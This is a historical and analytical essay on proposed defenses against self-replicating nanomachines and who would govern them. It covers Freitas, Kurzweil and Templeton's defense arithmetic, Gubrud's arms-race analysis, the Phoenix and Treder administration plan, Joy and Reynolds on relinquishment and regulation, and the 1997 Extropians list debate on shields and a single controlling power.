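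Kurzweil's ninety-minute estimate leaves out waste heat. If the last doubling took 108 seconds and released 100 megajoules per kilogram, the Earth's surface would exceed 3,000°C by Freitas's equation, and the heat would burn both the replicators and the biomass they feed on. They couldn't convert the whole biosphere that quickly, but they could complete about the first 35 doublings at full speed. This would take an hour and leave some 50 million tonnes of replicators spread across the planet. By Freitas's 4°C standard, the warming would become obvious only in the last few minutes of that hour. An attacker who wanted to kill rather than convert the whole biosphere could switch the replicators from copying to destruction at that point.

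So the attack defeats Freitas's argument from heat but not his argument for inspecting cells. If Kurzweil's seeds were in living cells, Freitas's network would find them millions of times a second or more and raise the alarm during the first phase. But a network that visits each cell once a year would reach and clear only about a twelfth of the seeds in a month, so most would remain when the second phase began. The network would have to work much faster than Freitas proposed, or speed up sharply at the first alarm. Kurzweil concluded that an immune system must be in place before such attacks become possible, and must catch replicators even when they are extremely sparse.

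### Must the defenders replicate?

Kurzweil also believed that this immune system would have to copy itself. He said so at a dinner with Brad Templeton of the Foresight Institute, and added that he suspected the institute had turned against self-replicating machines largely for political reasons. Templeton (2005) answered with an engineering argument in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*.

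Freitas had already given a simple condition for when defenders can manage without copying themselves. A fixed stock of defenders can hold a population of attackers steady if

mass of defenders ≥ (time to find and destroy one attacker ÷ attacker's copying time) × mass of attackers

Suppose the defenders need ten seconds per attacker and the attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds. Then 2,000 tonnes of defenders, about the mass of Freitas's worldwide network, can hold off 20,000 tonnes of attackers. Kurzweil's seeds would pass that limit about forty minutes into the second phase, and a fixed stock of defenders would then lose, however good its individual machines were.

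Templeton wanted permanent factories to make defenders that cannot copy themselves, much as bone marrow makes red blood cells. Suppose a self-copying defender takes an hour to make, with half the time spent on its working parts and half on its copying machinery. One such defender needs thirty hours to become a billion. A factory with a billion assembly devices can make a billion defenders without copying machinery in half an hour. Factories can also communicate by radio, which nanomachines are too small to use, so a new tactic can spread from one factory to all the others immediately. Templeton admitted that self-copying defenders would eventually outnumber those made by a factory of fixed size, so in an emergency the factories would build more assembly devices, while people kept control of the designs.

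The factories make a strong first line of defense, but in the half hour Templeton allows for the first new batch, Kurzweil's attackers, copying themselves every 100 seconds, would multiply more than 200,000-fold. Factories would also need power and have to stand close to every possible battlefield. In 1999 Billy Brown argued on the Extropians' list that defenders could rely on industrial fabricators and the power grid, and Leitl asked whether the grid ran on "magical fairy-dust". Factories can therefore replace self-copying defenders only if they are widespread, well stocked and able to run on their own supplies.

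If the defenders do have to copy themselves, Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" is one way to restrain them. Merkle described it in a 1994 paper on self-replicating systems, which Freitas cited as an example of inherently safe replication. The machines store no blueprint, so they have no plans of their own to mutate. An outside computer broadcasts building instructions one step at a time, and each machine carries out the steps it receives. A machine that drifts out of range can't make anything, and if the broadcast stops, all copying stops.

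A shield is vulnerable if its defenders need a signal to multiply. An enemy can jam the signal when the defenders are most needed, or learn to imitate it and control them. Local transmitters and encryption would reduce both risks. Requiring replicators to depend on a signal also doesn't restrain people who ignore the requirement.

### The NanoShield

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, made the most organized attempt to turn these ideas into a program. Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote its NanoShield proposal in 2006, partly in response to Drexler's warning and Freitas's own calculations. A later draft, version 0.90.2.13, opens by naming biological weapons and new diseases as probably the more immediate danger. The foundation also planned bunkers in case the NanoShield failed.

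When the Lifeboat Foundation began raising money for its NanoShield project, a spokesman conceded that it would not be paying for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms in the near future" (*Launch of NanoShield Fund*, 2008). (Utility fog is a hypothetical cloud of tiny linked robots.) The fund's first goal was a $30,000 theoretical study by Freitas.

In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, Freitas proposed a study to look for a natural obstacle to replicators. He explained that the reactions needed to build diamond atom by atom appear very reliable at about −193°C, but at room temperature competing reactions may put atoms in the wrong place. One such error can ruin a half-built copy, and a microscopic replicator has no room for spare production lines or for checking every step. A desktop factory could avoid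 this problem by refrigerating the part where it places atoms.

If Freitas is right, defenders gain a large advantage. Diamond replicators could not copy themselves in the open, but defensive robots built in cold factories would still work there because they would not have to build anything. Templeton's factories would then be a better defense than Kurzweil's self-copying defenders, which would suffer from the same errors as the attackers. But Freitas offered this only as a hint from early research, and only about diamond. An attacker might find another material that tolerates warmth, as living cells do.

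The computer scientist Scott Aaronson declined an invitation to join the foundation's scientific advisory board. In *Missing the boat*, he rated the risk of gray goo as small and doubted that anyone could say with confidence which protections would work against such unlikely events. His doubt is a fair objection to detailed plans for orbiting lasers, but a weaker objection to a cheap study of whether the threat is physically possible.

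### A shield that could destroy the world

Other critics feared the shield more than the attack. Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his novel *Nano*, called Drexler's active shields "seemingly suicidal". He assumed that AI would control them, and thought humanity would be safe only if the AI never made a mistake or turned hostile.

Marlow's alternative was a "superswarm" of simpler machines, present everywhere in the air, the oceans and the ground before any attack began. Each machine would continually transmit a signal that all was well. If the signals in some area weakened or stopped, the neighboring machines would attack from every side, so an enemy that destroyed machines or jammed their signals would trigger this response. Roving scout machines would have to report physically, at changing places and times. The swarm would multiply during a fight, preferably using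 material from the enemy. It would have no central command, so that working parts could destroy any part that malfunctioned or came under enemy control.

This removes the controlling AI that Marlow feared but keeps the danger. He insisted that a properly built swarm could not lose, but he assumed that it would recognize every enemy disguised as a friend. Decentralization protects against a fault in one region, but a fault in the program that every machine shares would leave no healthy part to respond. Marlow admitted that if the swarm turned hostile on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it", and he called his plan insane, though probably less insane than doing nothing.

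Freitas prefers defenders that cannot copy themselves, which is a better answer to Marlow's fear. Such machines could still do terrible damage if someone misdirected them, but they could not turn the planet into more of themselves, and their numbers would fall as they wore out. But without copying, there may be too few of them to stop an attack like the one Kurzweil describes.

Bill Joy made a broader objection in late 2000, writing in reply to Freitas that any such shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas and Merkle answered, much as Drexler had, that a ban on research would mainly hold back the responsible groups that might build defenses. They proposed banning only the most dangerous machines, regulating the rest according to risk, watching for violations and putting defenses in place beforehand. They noted that by 2003 even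 Joy wanted to "give the good guys a head start". Their reply makes a convincing case for researching defenses, but Joy had objected to deploying a shield. A head start gives builders time to test one in sealed laboratories, but those tests can't prove that it will be safe once it is everywhere.

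## Who would run a defense that covered the whole world?

Even a shield that worked perfectly would need someone to decide what it attacks. Drexler wanted an alliance of democracies to build it, with built-in constraints to prevent the builders from misusing it. Other writers proposed police machines under nobody's authority, a common security system for all nations, an international administration for the technology, a halt to the research, or rules not much stricter than those for biotechnology.

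### Police without officers

"Blue goo" is a mass of police nanomachines that fight gray goo. Nanotechnology Now's online glossary, *Goos & Pastes*, credits the term to Alan Lovejoy and tentatively dates the idea to 1989. In the undated entry *blue goo* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the police machines would also clean up hazardous waste, restore the ozone layer, prevent bad breath, and promote "truth, justice, and the American way". The list is a joke, but machines able to police every replicator on Earth could do many other things, and the idea of blue goo doesn't limit them to fighting gray goo.

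Chris Phoenix, who wrote the glossary's definition, objected on practical grounds that blue goo could easily make too much of itself and would be hard to clean up, even to replace it with a later version. He preferred machines that could not copy themselves, which he called "paste". The difficulty of removing blue goo is also a political problem, because people could not repeal a law while machines they were unable to remove kept enforcing it.

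"Nanarchy" takes the idea further. Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary N* defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots "without any human control". It credits the term to the computer scientist Mark S. Miller but gives no date. It credits "nanarchist", which has nearly the opposite meaning, to Eli Brandt in October 1991. A nanarchist is someone who gets around government control to use nanotechnology, or who advocates doing so.

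The definition of nanarchy doesn't include a reason to want it, but its appeal to libertarians is easy to infer. Any organization strong enough to stop dangerous replicators could do a great deal else, and its officials could take bribes, favor their friends and stretch their powers. Machines with a short, fixed list of rules would do none of this. They might stop people from killing one another or building replicators, and otherwise leave them alone. That is close to the minimal state many libertarians want, and there would be no politicians to expand it.

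The same features give a libertarian good reason for alarm. Whoever wrote the rules would have more power than any legislator. A police officer or a jury can refuse to apply a rule that gives an absurd result in an unforeseen case, but the machines could not, and nobody could overrule them. The machines would also have to watch everyone. A believer in the Extropians' "spontaneous order" could therefore see nanarchy as either the smallest possible government or the most complete one. The Sysop, an AI overseer that Yudkowsky later described, can be seen in the same two ways. Miller named the idea of nanarchy, but that does not prove he wanted it. Decades later, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) looked to decentralized approaches instead.

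### Why rival states might not stay at peace

Blue goo and nanarchy both assume the police are already in place. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland asked what would happen before then if several countries had molecular manufacturing and separate armies. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a Foresight Institute conference paper that Bostrom later cited, he argued that such countries could not keep a stable armed peace.

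Gubrud doubted that there would be a leading force. He thought a country that spent heavily to get ahead would gain a few years at most. It would then have to decide whether to "impose a world order that prevents the rise of a competitor" or face a rival with similar weapons. Nuclear arsenals would deter it for a long time, and the leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to attack a country that had not provoked them. Gubrud therefore expected several countries to acquire the technology at about the same time.

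Countries would have new reasons to quarrel. Those that could make everything they needed from local materials would trade less, and so would lose a strong common interest in stability. Automation would put many of their people out of work. The new machines would also make it possible to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space on a large scale, and nobody had settled who owned the resources there.

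Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy to show why such quarrels could end in war. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first brings one.

Gubrud thought that self-copying factories virtually guaranteed an unstable arms race. If they could double in about fifteen minutes, a country might go from a small arsenal to the limit of its raw materials in as little as a day. A government that hesitated for an hour would miss four doublings and fall behind by about sixteen to one, and he thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The lead would be temporary, because a late starter with equal resources would reach the same limit an hour after the leader. But each government would have to worry about what the other might do in that hour, and the safest way to avoid falling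 behind would be to start first.

The two sides would still be in danger after reaching the limit. Their machines would be mixed together throughout the oceans and in orbit, within easy reach of one another. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment, while the victim's alarm could travel no faster than light and would be delayed further at each relay. As the machines multiplied, opposing machines would be closer together, so an attack would take less time. Missile submarines had made the Cold War more stable because they were hard to find, but they could not hide in a sea full of tiny sensors.

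Gubrud was less certain about nuclear weapons. Deep shelters, cheap interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs could weaken nuclear deterrence, but the same factories could produce millions of warheads. In the body of the paper he was unsure whether commanders would stay calm under that threat, yet he concluded that deterrence "will become obsolete", which is more than he had shown.

He also thought that AI could produce much the same danger without assemblers. A fully automated industry can, by definition, build more of itself, even if much more slowly than molecular machines can. He thought the worst case was both technologies arriving together, because AI would speed up the design of molecular machines, which would make far more powerful computers.

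### A common security system

Gubrud proposed a political remedy that he wanted governments to begin before any race started. They would let one another monitor their territory to confirm that nobody was producing huge masses of weapons or preparing the factories to do so. He considered this more practical than a ban on using assemblers to make weapons, which many people would dismiss as unverifiable. He also wanted a treaty against weapons in orbit, agreements on the resources of the sea and space, and further nuclear disarmament. Eventually, he wrote, the world would need an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime". Nations would agree on common laws but keep their own laws and customs at home, rather than form a world government that might become a tyranny.

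This plan is fragile because countries could rearm quickly. If a country can fill its arsenals in a day, inspectors can't rely on finding them empty and have to watch the factories instead. Gubrud expected early factories to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid, and specialized materials, which inspectors could look for. More advanced factories would take raw materials from their surroundings and build whatever facilities they needed, so inspection would become harder as the weapons became more dangerous.

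Gubrud admitted that such arrangements would probably collapse if nations kept threatening one another. This is a good reason to want a common security system rather than a set of treaties among rival armies. But such a system would need its own force to use against a country that broke the rules, and he said little about who would command that force.

### An administration for the technology

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix ran with Mike Treder, also feared an arms race. The two wanted an international administration to oversee all molecular manufacturing, including its civilian uses. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* repeats the argument that countries able to make what they need will depend less on one another.

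An early version of the plan appears in Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology*, an undated post signed "Chris" and evidently by Phoenix, who had worked on the idea with Robert Chappell. It builds on the writer Jane Jacobs's distinction between the ethics of people who guard things and those of people who trade. Phoenix added a third group that Pat Gratton had identified, people who share information freely, such as programmers who give away their software. He proposed an "interlateral organization" with a branch for each group. Each branch would work out its own policy, and the three would then bargain. The top level would rely on a balance of power rather than democracy, though a branch could hold votes internally.

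The organization would have a very wide remit:

- surveillance and enforcement to control the independent development of assemblers;
- inspection of military programs;
- certification of products and of the people who develop them;
- research programs;
- education, media relations and "propaganda";
- disputes over what people may make, such as mind-altering drugs or birth control.

The commercial branch, or a parallel body, would also control when and where the technology was used. Phoenix wanted only enough regulation for reasonable safety, because stricter rules would encourage black markets and secret military work. All the major industrial nations would have representatives in the guardian branch.

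Phoenix soon became less confident that one organization could hold all three groups. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002), he argued that even separate branches within one organization would be difficult to maintain, since soldiers, merchants and free-software programmers work by incompatible rules. He now wanted several organizations with clear lines of responsibility, including a nanotechnology police force with "broad powers to exert force on random people or property". He thought it crucial that nobody could corrupt this force.

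His safeguard was the guardians' code of ethics, under which they are to shun trade and keep outsiders at a distance. These rules may well reduce bribery, but they do much less to stop honest officers from abusing their power. The same code permits deception "for the sake of the task" and recommends vengeance. Separating the organizations also leaves most of the force with the guardians, and the merchants and programmers would have to restrain them.

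Treder presented the plan at an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany. He and Phoenix called their paper on it "Three Systems of Ethics", and later "Three Systems of Action". Treder announced the plan in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, where he said that an international structure might take twenty years to build and that the technology could arrive sooner. The paper's summary, reproduced in the Finnish blog post *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), divides the work among guardians, companies and information groups. Guardians are sometimes necessary because the other two groups will not always take proper precautions. Companies have to pay for much of the development. Information groups have to spread the benefits, because neither guardians nor companies can be expected to give away nearly unlimited wealth.

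Much of the control would be built into the machines. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* favors widespread use of personal factories, provided that what they can make is restricted, and calls an unregulated factory "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands". A restricted factory is a desktop-sized version of Drexler's limited assembler. It lets the authorities prevent many dangerous products from being made, which is far less intrusive than sending robots to inspect every living cell.

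But a single unrestricted factory could undo the system. In his 2002 paper, Phoenix imagined a two-pound tabletop factory that could copy itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of methanol. Once one owner had removed the restriction, thousands of people could soon have unrestricted copies, and the police would have to search private homes for them. IEET's *A Time to Prepare* gives the center's own warning that small factories would be easy to smuggle, and that attempts to prevent their misuse could lead to abusive restrictions and constant surveillance.

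The center didn't want any one country to run the system. *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) defined responsible use as preventing both an arms race and a monopoly by one nation, bloc or corporation. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the catastrophes that molecular manufacturing might bring. They understood the danger better than most advocates of global control, but they had found no reliable way to prevent it.

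### Give up the research, or regulate it lightly

Bill Joy thought the world should avoid needing such a defense. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He rejected Drexler's shield because it might attack the living world, much as a faulty immune system attacks its own body. He expected relinquishment to be hard but not impossible to verify, and thought inspectors could learn from the treaties on biological weapons. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

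Joy accepted that this would lead to deaths that better technology could have prevented. He has a strong point about the enforcers, because inspectors who visit laboratories can abuse their position but don't command a self-copying police force that could go wrong everywhere at once.

The law professor Glenn Reynolds thought that relinquishment could not work. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, argued that a voluntary halt would have to become a harsh legal ban, and that any ban would run into four problems:

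- Definition: a ban on assemblers alone would allow nearly all the research that leads to them, while a broad ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology.
- Concealment: researchers mostly needed computers and special microscopes, which some laboratories built themselves, so inspectors would have nothing as obvious as a uranium plant to look for.
- Bureaucracy: honest researchers would wait for permits while secret ones carried on.
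- Perfection: a ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the research could still leave a few rogue states with a monopoly, and everyone else without countermeasures.

Concealment is a serious problem for a ban on early research, but less so for a ban on the final stages. Gubrud expected a serious effort to build assemblers to cost billions of dollars and employ many teams, which would be much harder to hide than a homemade microscope. Reynolds agreed that telltale equipment would appear as the work advanced, but thought that by then a ban would have no credibility. This is a political judgment, and it might be wrong if the public were frightened enough.

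Reynolds also considered keeping the research secret and military, with some discoveries "born classified", as in American nuclear law. He could see why a government might try this, since superior weapons had given the Western powers control of much of the world in the nineteenth century. He thought it might work for a time. But his examples of military uses included devices that altered brain chemistry and could make a population "love Big Brother". Secrecy would make it harder for citizens to learn whether their own government had such devices.

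Reynolds preferred modest regulation and strong civilian research, modeled on early biotechnology. In the 1970s biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health then issued safety guidelines. For nanotechnology, he looked at limits on access, export controls, professional ethics and inherently safe designs, along with the Foresight Institute's guidelines. He warned that strict rules against new risks can increase the total risk.

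The biotechnology example shows that scientists can agree to prevent accidents, which most of them want to do anyway, but it is much less reassuring about someone who wants to build a weapon. Reynolds thought gray goo would be quite difficult to make on purpose, and cited Freitas's calculations. But Freitas had concluded from the same calculations that the world needed close monitoring and prepared defenses. The argument from perfection also works against Reynolds, because a lightly regulated world would miss at least as many secret projects as a strict ban. He has to answer that free research would produce countermeasures in time, but somebody would still have to run any worldwide shield among them.

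### How the proposals compare

Gubrud and Phoenix relied on several parties to restrain one another, while Joy and Reynolds tried to avoid creating a powerful enforcer. Nanarchy depends entirely on getting the rules right beforehand.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who enforces | What they monitor | Check on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanarchy | Whoever writes the rules | Machines without human control | Anything the rules cover | Fixed rules, with no appeal |
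| Gubrud's common security system | Nations, by agreement | A joint security system | Weapons and the factories that make them | Mutual inspection; local laws stay with each nation |
| Phoenix and Treder's administration | Guardian, commercial and information groups | Guardian organizations | Assembler development, factory products and military programs | Bargaining among the groups; the guardians' code |
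| Joy's relinquishment | Governments and scientists | Inspectors, and scientists who report violations | Research in forbidden fields | Openness; no police machines |
| Reynolds's light regulation | Regulators and the scientific profession | Mostly existing authorities and professional bodies | Access, exports and the safety of designs | Limited powers |

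## How did the 1997 Extropian debate move from shields to a single power?

Members of the Extropians' mailing list had argued over most of these choices in August and September 1997, before Freitas, Joy or Phoenix published their proposals. The discussion began with nuclear proliferation and reached active shields two days later. Within another week, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had agreed that a single group might have to control nanotechnology. Bostrom was then a graduate student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky was seventeen. They reached this view mainly because they feared a surprise attack, not by showing that a shield needs a single owner. Many of the people who replied thought the fear was exaggerated.

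### The arithmetic of private bombs

In *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, posted on August 18, Bostrom (1997) asked the list, and Robin Hanson in particular, how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He thought an early stage of nanotechnology might let people destroy all intelligent life on Earth before anyone had settled space. He suggested a world government as one possible answer, and asked whether anybody knew how to set one up or had a better idea.

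He had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear weapon, and he answered them with a short calculation. Suppose *N* people each own a bomb, a fraction *p* of them would use it, and each bomb kills *k* people. Then

deaths = *N* × *p* × *k*

Bostrom put *k* at more than a million and thought *p* was probably more than one in a million. If so, their product is more than one, and the deaths would exceed the population, whatever its size. In 1997 the world had about 5.9 billion people. By his estimates, at least 5,900 of them would be willing to use the bombs, and they would kill at least 5.9 billion.

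Taken literally, this is too strong, because a bomb kills a million people only in a large city. The world had a few hundred cities of that size, so the later bombs would kill far fewer. But losing those cities is enough to defeat the case for private bombs. Replicators would not be limited by the number of large cities, because a successful one keeps spreading. If one release can kill everybody, one willing user is enough, and a shield that stopped 99.9 percent of 5,900 attacks would still let about six through.

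The calculation is a good argument against letting everybody have such weapons, but it does little to justify a single owner, because the danger falls quickly as the number of owners falls. If a hundred governments had the weapons and were no more reckless than private citizens, the chance that any of them would use one would be about one in ten thousand.

### Testing the immune system

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher, recommended that people in a nanotech world invest in active shields, preferably several. On August 20, Bostrom asked whether anybody knew of work on the feasibility of such shields. Drexler had told him that he believed a stable situation with nanotechnology and intelligent life was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but he feared that the only way to reach it might be to "tunnel" through an impossible region, as a quantum particle can pass through a barrier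 it lacks the energy to climb. A civilization can't do this, so it might not survive to reach a stable situation even if one is possible.

Sandberg answered that immune systems already do fairly well against natural "goo", though they use a lot of energy. He therefore thought that shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, and that in the future even people's equipment might get mild infections. The next day Bostrom asked whether he meant a wall around the protected area or a defense that permeated it. An attacker could probably blow a hole in a wall with fewer resources than the defenders would need to rebuild it, and nanomachines sent through the hole would find nothing inside to stop them. A permeating defense would avoid that problem, but Bostrom worried that an enemy would design its nanomachines, whereas natural parasites evolved, although the defenders could design their machines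 too. He also worried that the enemy's machines might use chemical reactions that no living thing had ever faced.

Sandberg replied that animals have both a skin and an immune system. He thought secrecy would help against designed parasites, since an attacker who knows a defense can exploit it, as the AIDS virus exploits the immune system. He therefore thought people should design and evolve their defenses, to make each defense unique. He added that a good basic structure would slow an infection long enough for its victim to call for technical help.

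Yudkowsky attacked the immune-system comparison on August 25. An immune system is far more sophisticated than a virus, he wrote, and people still fall ill. He argued that the only reason viruses don't kill everyone is that dead hosts are bad for viruses. If a virus were as sophisticated as the immune system, the immune system would have no chance. He concluded that "it is easier to destroy than create", which he repeated so often that Sandberg called it a mantra. Sandberg pointed out that viruses don't move through the body unopposed, since a man of normal build carries about a kilogram of immune cells.

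Hal Finney raised a different objection. He wrote that a virus mostly creates, because it makes more viruses, and that the damage is largely a side effect. Gray goo would also have to copy itself to be effective, and its copying machinery would be as open to attack as anything it was trying to eat. He therefore thought the right comparison was between predators, such as lions and bears, rather than between predator and prey. Bostrom answered that someone could design nanomachines "interested solely in destruction". Finney is right that such machines would still have to multiply first, and that a defender could attack them while they did. But his objection doesn't answer Yudkowsky's remark about dead hosts. Natural selection works against a virus that kills too well, but it would not restrain somebody who wanted to kill everyone.

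The immune system is therefore good evidence that a defense spread throughout a body can hold off evolved replicators, but only weak evidence that one could hold off replicators designed by an enemy. Nobody on the list had better evidence about designed replicators.

### From a small group to a single one

Yudkowsky had already said on August 24 that a single entity or a small group would control the technology, because giving it to everybody would be like handing every human being the launch buttons for the world's nuclear weapons. Sandberg asked for hard calculations and warned that fear is the best way to make people flock to an "obvious solution", especially an authoritarian one.

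Yudkowsky replied by asking how long a nanomachine would need to build a nuclear weapon. Sandberg assumed that a bomb takes 10 kilograms of uranium-235, that a tonne of the Earth's crust holds 2 grams of uranium, and that 0.72 percent of this uranium is that isotope. He calculated that the machines would have to process about 7,000 tonnes of rock, which he guessed would take around a week. He evidently treated 0.72 percent as 0.72, because his figures actually give nearly 700,000 tonnes. The correct result strengthens his case that ordinary ground is a poor place to make bombs, though an attacker could go to a uranium mine. Sandberg thought people should worry more about a "nano-ebola".

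Yudkowsky answered that nobody could make quantitative comparisons between systems that did not exist. That is a fair reply to a demand for exact numbers, but it also weakens his own conclusion, which depends on how likely a first strike with nanotechnology is to succeed. In his August 25 message, he had compared nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, which are stable under mutual assured destruction as long as each side can retaliate after an attack. He thought that having more than two nuclear powers made the world less stable. Nanotechnology would be much the same, he wrote, except that a first strike would have a different chance of success. If that chance was high enough, deterrence would fail, and the technology "should be confined to a *single* group".

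Bostrom agreed the next day, adding only that the group could be democratic. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a "democratic" group could be either one in which everyone on Earth has a vote or a single democratic country ruling over people who have none.

This argument does not involve shields. Yudkowsky had argued that widespread ownership was dangerous because immune systems are weak. He had also argued that even a few owners might be too many because a first strike could succeed, though nobody in the thread estimated the chance of that.

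### Bostrom looks for a consensus

On August 27 Finney complained that he could no longer follow the discussion, because people were not distinguishing attackers who wanted to destroy all life from those who wanted to destroy only their competitors, or a sole possessor of the technology from one group among many. Two days later Bostrom argued that a lone fanatic would be dangerous only once nanotechnology was available to ordinary people. Until then, the question was what the big, leading institutions would do with it.

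On September 3, Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, listed four claims on which he hoped the participants had nearly agreed:

1. If technological research continues, someone will eventually develop nanotechnology.
2. An immune system would work only if it were global.
3. Without one, all life on Earth would soon become extinct if everybody could make their own nanotech machines.
4. Leaving ethics aside, a nanotech power able to eliminate its competitors, or to stop them from arising, would gain more than it lost by doing so.

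The participants had not reached the near consensus that Bostrom described. Sandberg rejected the claims about immune systems and extinction, and felt that Bostrom had biased the summary toward his own view. Eric Watt Forste wrote that he had to register his disagreement because Bostrom had called the list a near consensus. Damien Sullivan, who posted as The Low Golden Willow, began his reply with "Nope" and saw no reason to assume that anyone could build Drexler's kind of machine.

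 Sullivan also doubted that the first nanotech power would act on game theory, since people follow their own emotional morality.

Bostrom joked the next day that he had been looking for a consensus of the wise, meaning those who largely agreed with him. He then revised the list to say that someone would "likely" develop nanotechnology, specify that human life would end, and describe accidental gray goo as a fairly mild danger compared with goo built for attack. He left the claim about eliminating competitors unchanged.

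With the earlier messages, the revised list makes up an argument that runs roughly as follows:

- If research continues, somebody will probably build the technology.
- If most people have it, somebody will release a deadly replicator.
- A small protected area can't hold out once hostile replicators have taken over everything around it, so defenses must cover nearly the whole Earth.
- The first power to master the technology will be able to defeat its rivals or keep them from arising.
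- That power would gain by doing so.
- One power will therefore probably end up in control.

The claims about the first power do not follow from the need for worldwide defenses. Arguing directly from a global defense to a single controller would also require the premise that only one party can run such a defense, which Bostrom did not supply.

### Islands and seas

The case for worldwide coverage rests on what Yudkowsky called "destruction by induction". If attackers can always destroy one cell of a defense, they can repeat the attack until nothing is left. Suppose 10,000 tonnes of goo surround a city with 1,000 tonnes of defending machines, and each side loses equal amounts in every clash. When the city has lost all its machines, 9,000 tonnes of goo remain. The city can survive only if it regrows faster than the goo destroys it, or if it has parts that nothing can break. Yudkowsky thought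 of several ways to give defenders such an advantage, but most needed exotic materials, while attackers needed little more than good explosives.

The same arithmetic favors the defenders while the goo is rare. By August 28 Yudkowsky had concluded that if anyone released nanotechnology on Earth, the defenses would have to be everywhere, even in the molten core, so that goo could never become a "sea". He also considered moving everyone off Earth first.

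In the exchange that Yudkowsky quoted, Sandberg argued that defense is easier because a defending machine might only have to stick to the attacking goo and clog it, while the goo would have to copy itself, break in and protect itself. Yudkowsky asked why the goo couldn't clog the defenders in the same way, though he granted that it may be easier to keep a mass inert than active. Despite this disagreement, Sandberg also thought that the ultimate defense would be immune systems everywhere, protecting even "the himalayas, squirrels and grass".

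Bostrom generalized Yudkowsky's image into a rule that a sea beats an island once both have reached some minimum level of technology. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the levels had to be equal. He added that personal immune systems could stop scattered spores but not seas. Sullivan objected that a city could defeat a first wave and grow stronger by cannibalizing the remains. On September 5 Bostrom narrowed his claim to the long run, arguing that the sea would eventually reach whatever level of technology it needed.

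Sullivan was baffled by this. He argued that mindless goo doesn't learn, and that even if somebody intelligent were behind it, they would be one laboratory against many cities. In an earlier message, he had imagined New York as the last city on Earth. It holds off the goo with concrete moats and water hoses while its researchers study captured machines, and then they release a predator that reconquers the world. But Sullivan had assumed the goo could not communicate internally and therefore could not make explosives, which ruled out the attack that worried Yudkowsky. Mark Grant added that living things have been islands in a sea of bacteria for billions of years. He had seen no good proof that designers could make attacking goo more effective than defending goo.

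The island loses if the two sides have equal technology and trade losses evenly, but Sullivan gave a good reason to expect neither condition to hold. His reason is much weaker if a capable government directs the sea of replicators. Stopping replicators early also takes fewer resources than fighting a sea of them, and Sullivan himself expected somebody's immune system to protect most of the world in practice.

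### One shield or many?

A defense can cover the whole world without having a single owner. Carl Feynman, a software engineer, made this point on the day the first list appeared, writing that no large area should go without an immune system but that he could easily imagine "multiple, overlapping ones". Curt Adams thought that several would be necessary, because any immune system will fail at some point, and if the whole world depends on one, "it's all over". Another member wrote that everyone making their own nanotech machines would itself be the global immune system, and that the alternative was a central one, which nobody on the list should want.

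Bostrom accepted the point about ownership. His revised list left open whether the immune system would be "unique and monolithic or otherwise". On September 5 he restated the requirement for a world with several powers, where each part had to have one immune system or another protecting it. So he did not make the mistake of inferring a single controller from a global defense, though a reader who sees only the first list could easily think he did.

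The missing premise would have to concern how neighboring shields interact. Machines that can destroy replicators can probably destroy another shield's machines too, so the owners of separate shields might face the same pressure to strike first that Gubrud saw between rival armies. But this repeats Yudkowsky's point about first strikes, which would apply equally to powers without shields, so the need for global coverage adds little to the argument.

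### Would the first power win?

Finney expected a world of shifting "war zones" between fairly stable regions. Cooperating replicators would dominate the stable regions, and he thought they might have the advantage because the madmen would fight one another as well as everybody else. Bostrom's intuitions were exactly the opposite. Finney's prediction seemed to him to assume that the first nanopower would not gain world dominion, which he found very dubious. He also doubted that the war zones would be stable, but admitted he had no short explanation.

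Grant replied with imaginary messages from the Extropians' lists of two parallel universes. In 1937 someone suspects that the first nuclear power will gain world dominion, and in 1337 someone suspects the same of the first power to have gunpowder. Grant wrote that people had often feared a new weapon would let its owner take over the world, but a balance of power had soon formed wherever several groups could develop it. He allowed for one difference, which was that a group might already be powerful enough to prevent competing research.

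Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days. Nuclear weapons could have done it too, he said, "but we didn't". He added that nanotechnology reproduces, so everyone could have it. He conceded that with three or four owners the world might be about as stable as it was in 1997, depending on the odds of a first strike, but he thought it would be doomed with more than a hundred. Forste complained that Yudkowsky was using the present tense for a technology that did not exist. The complaint has some substance, since the claim about subduing an enemy within days was itself in dispute.

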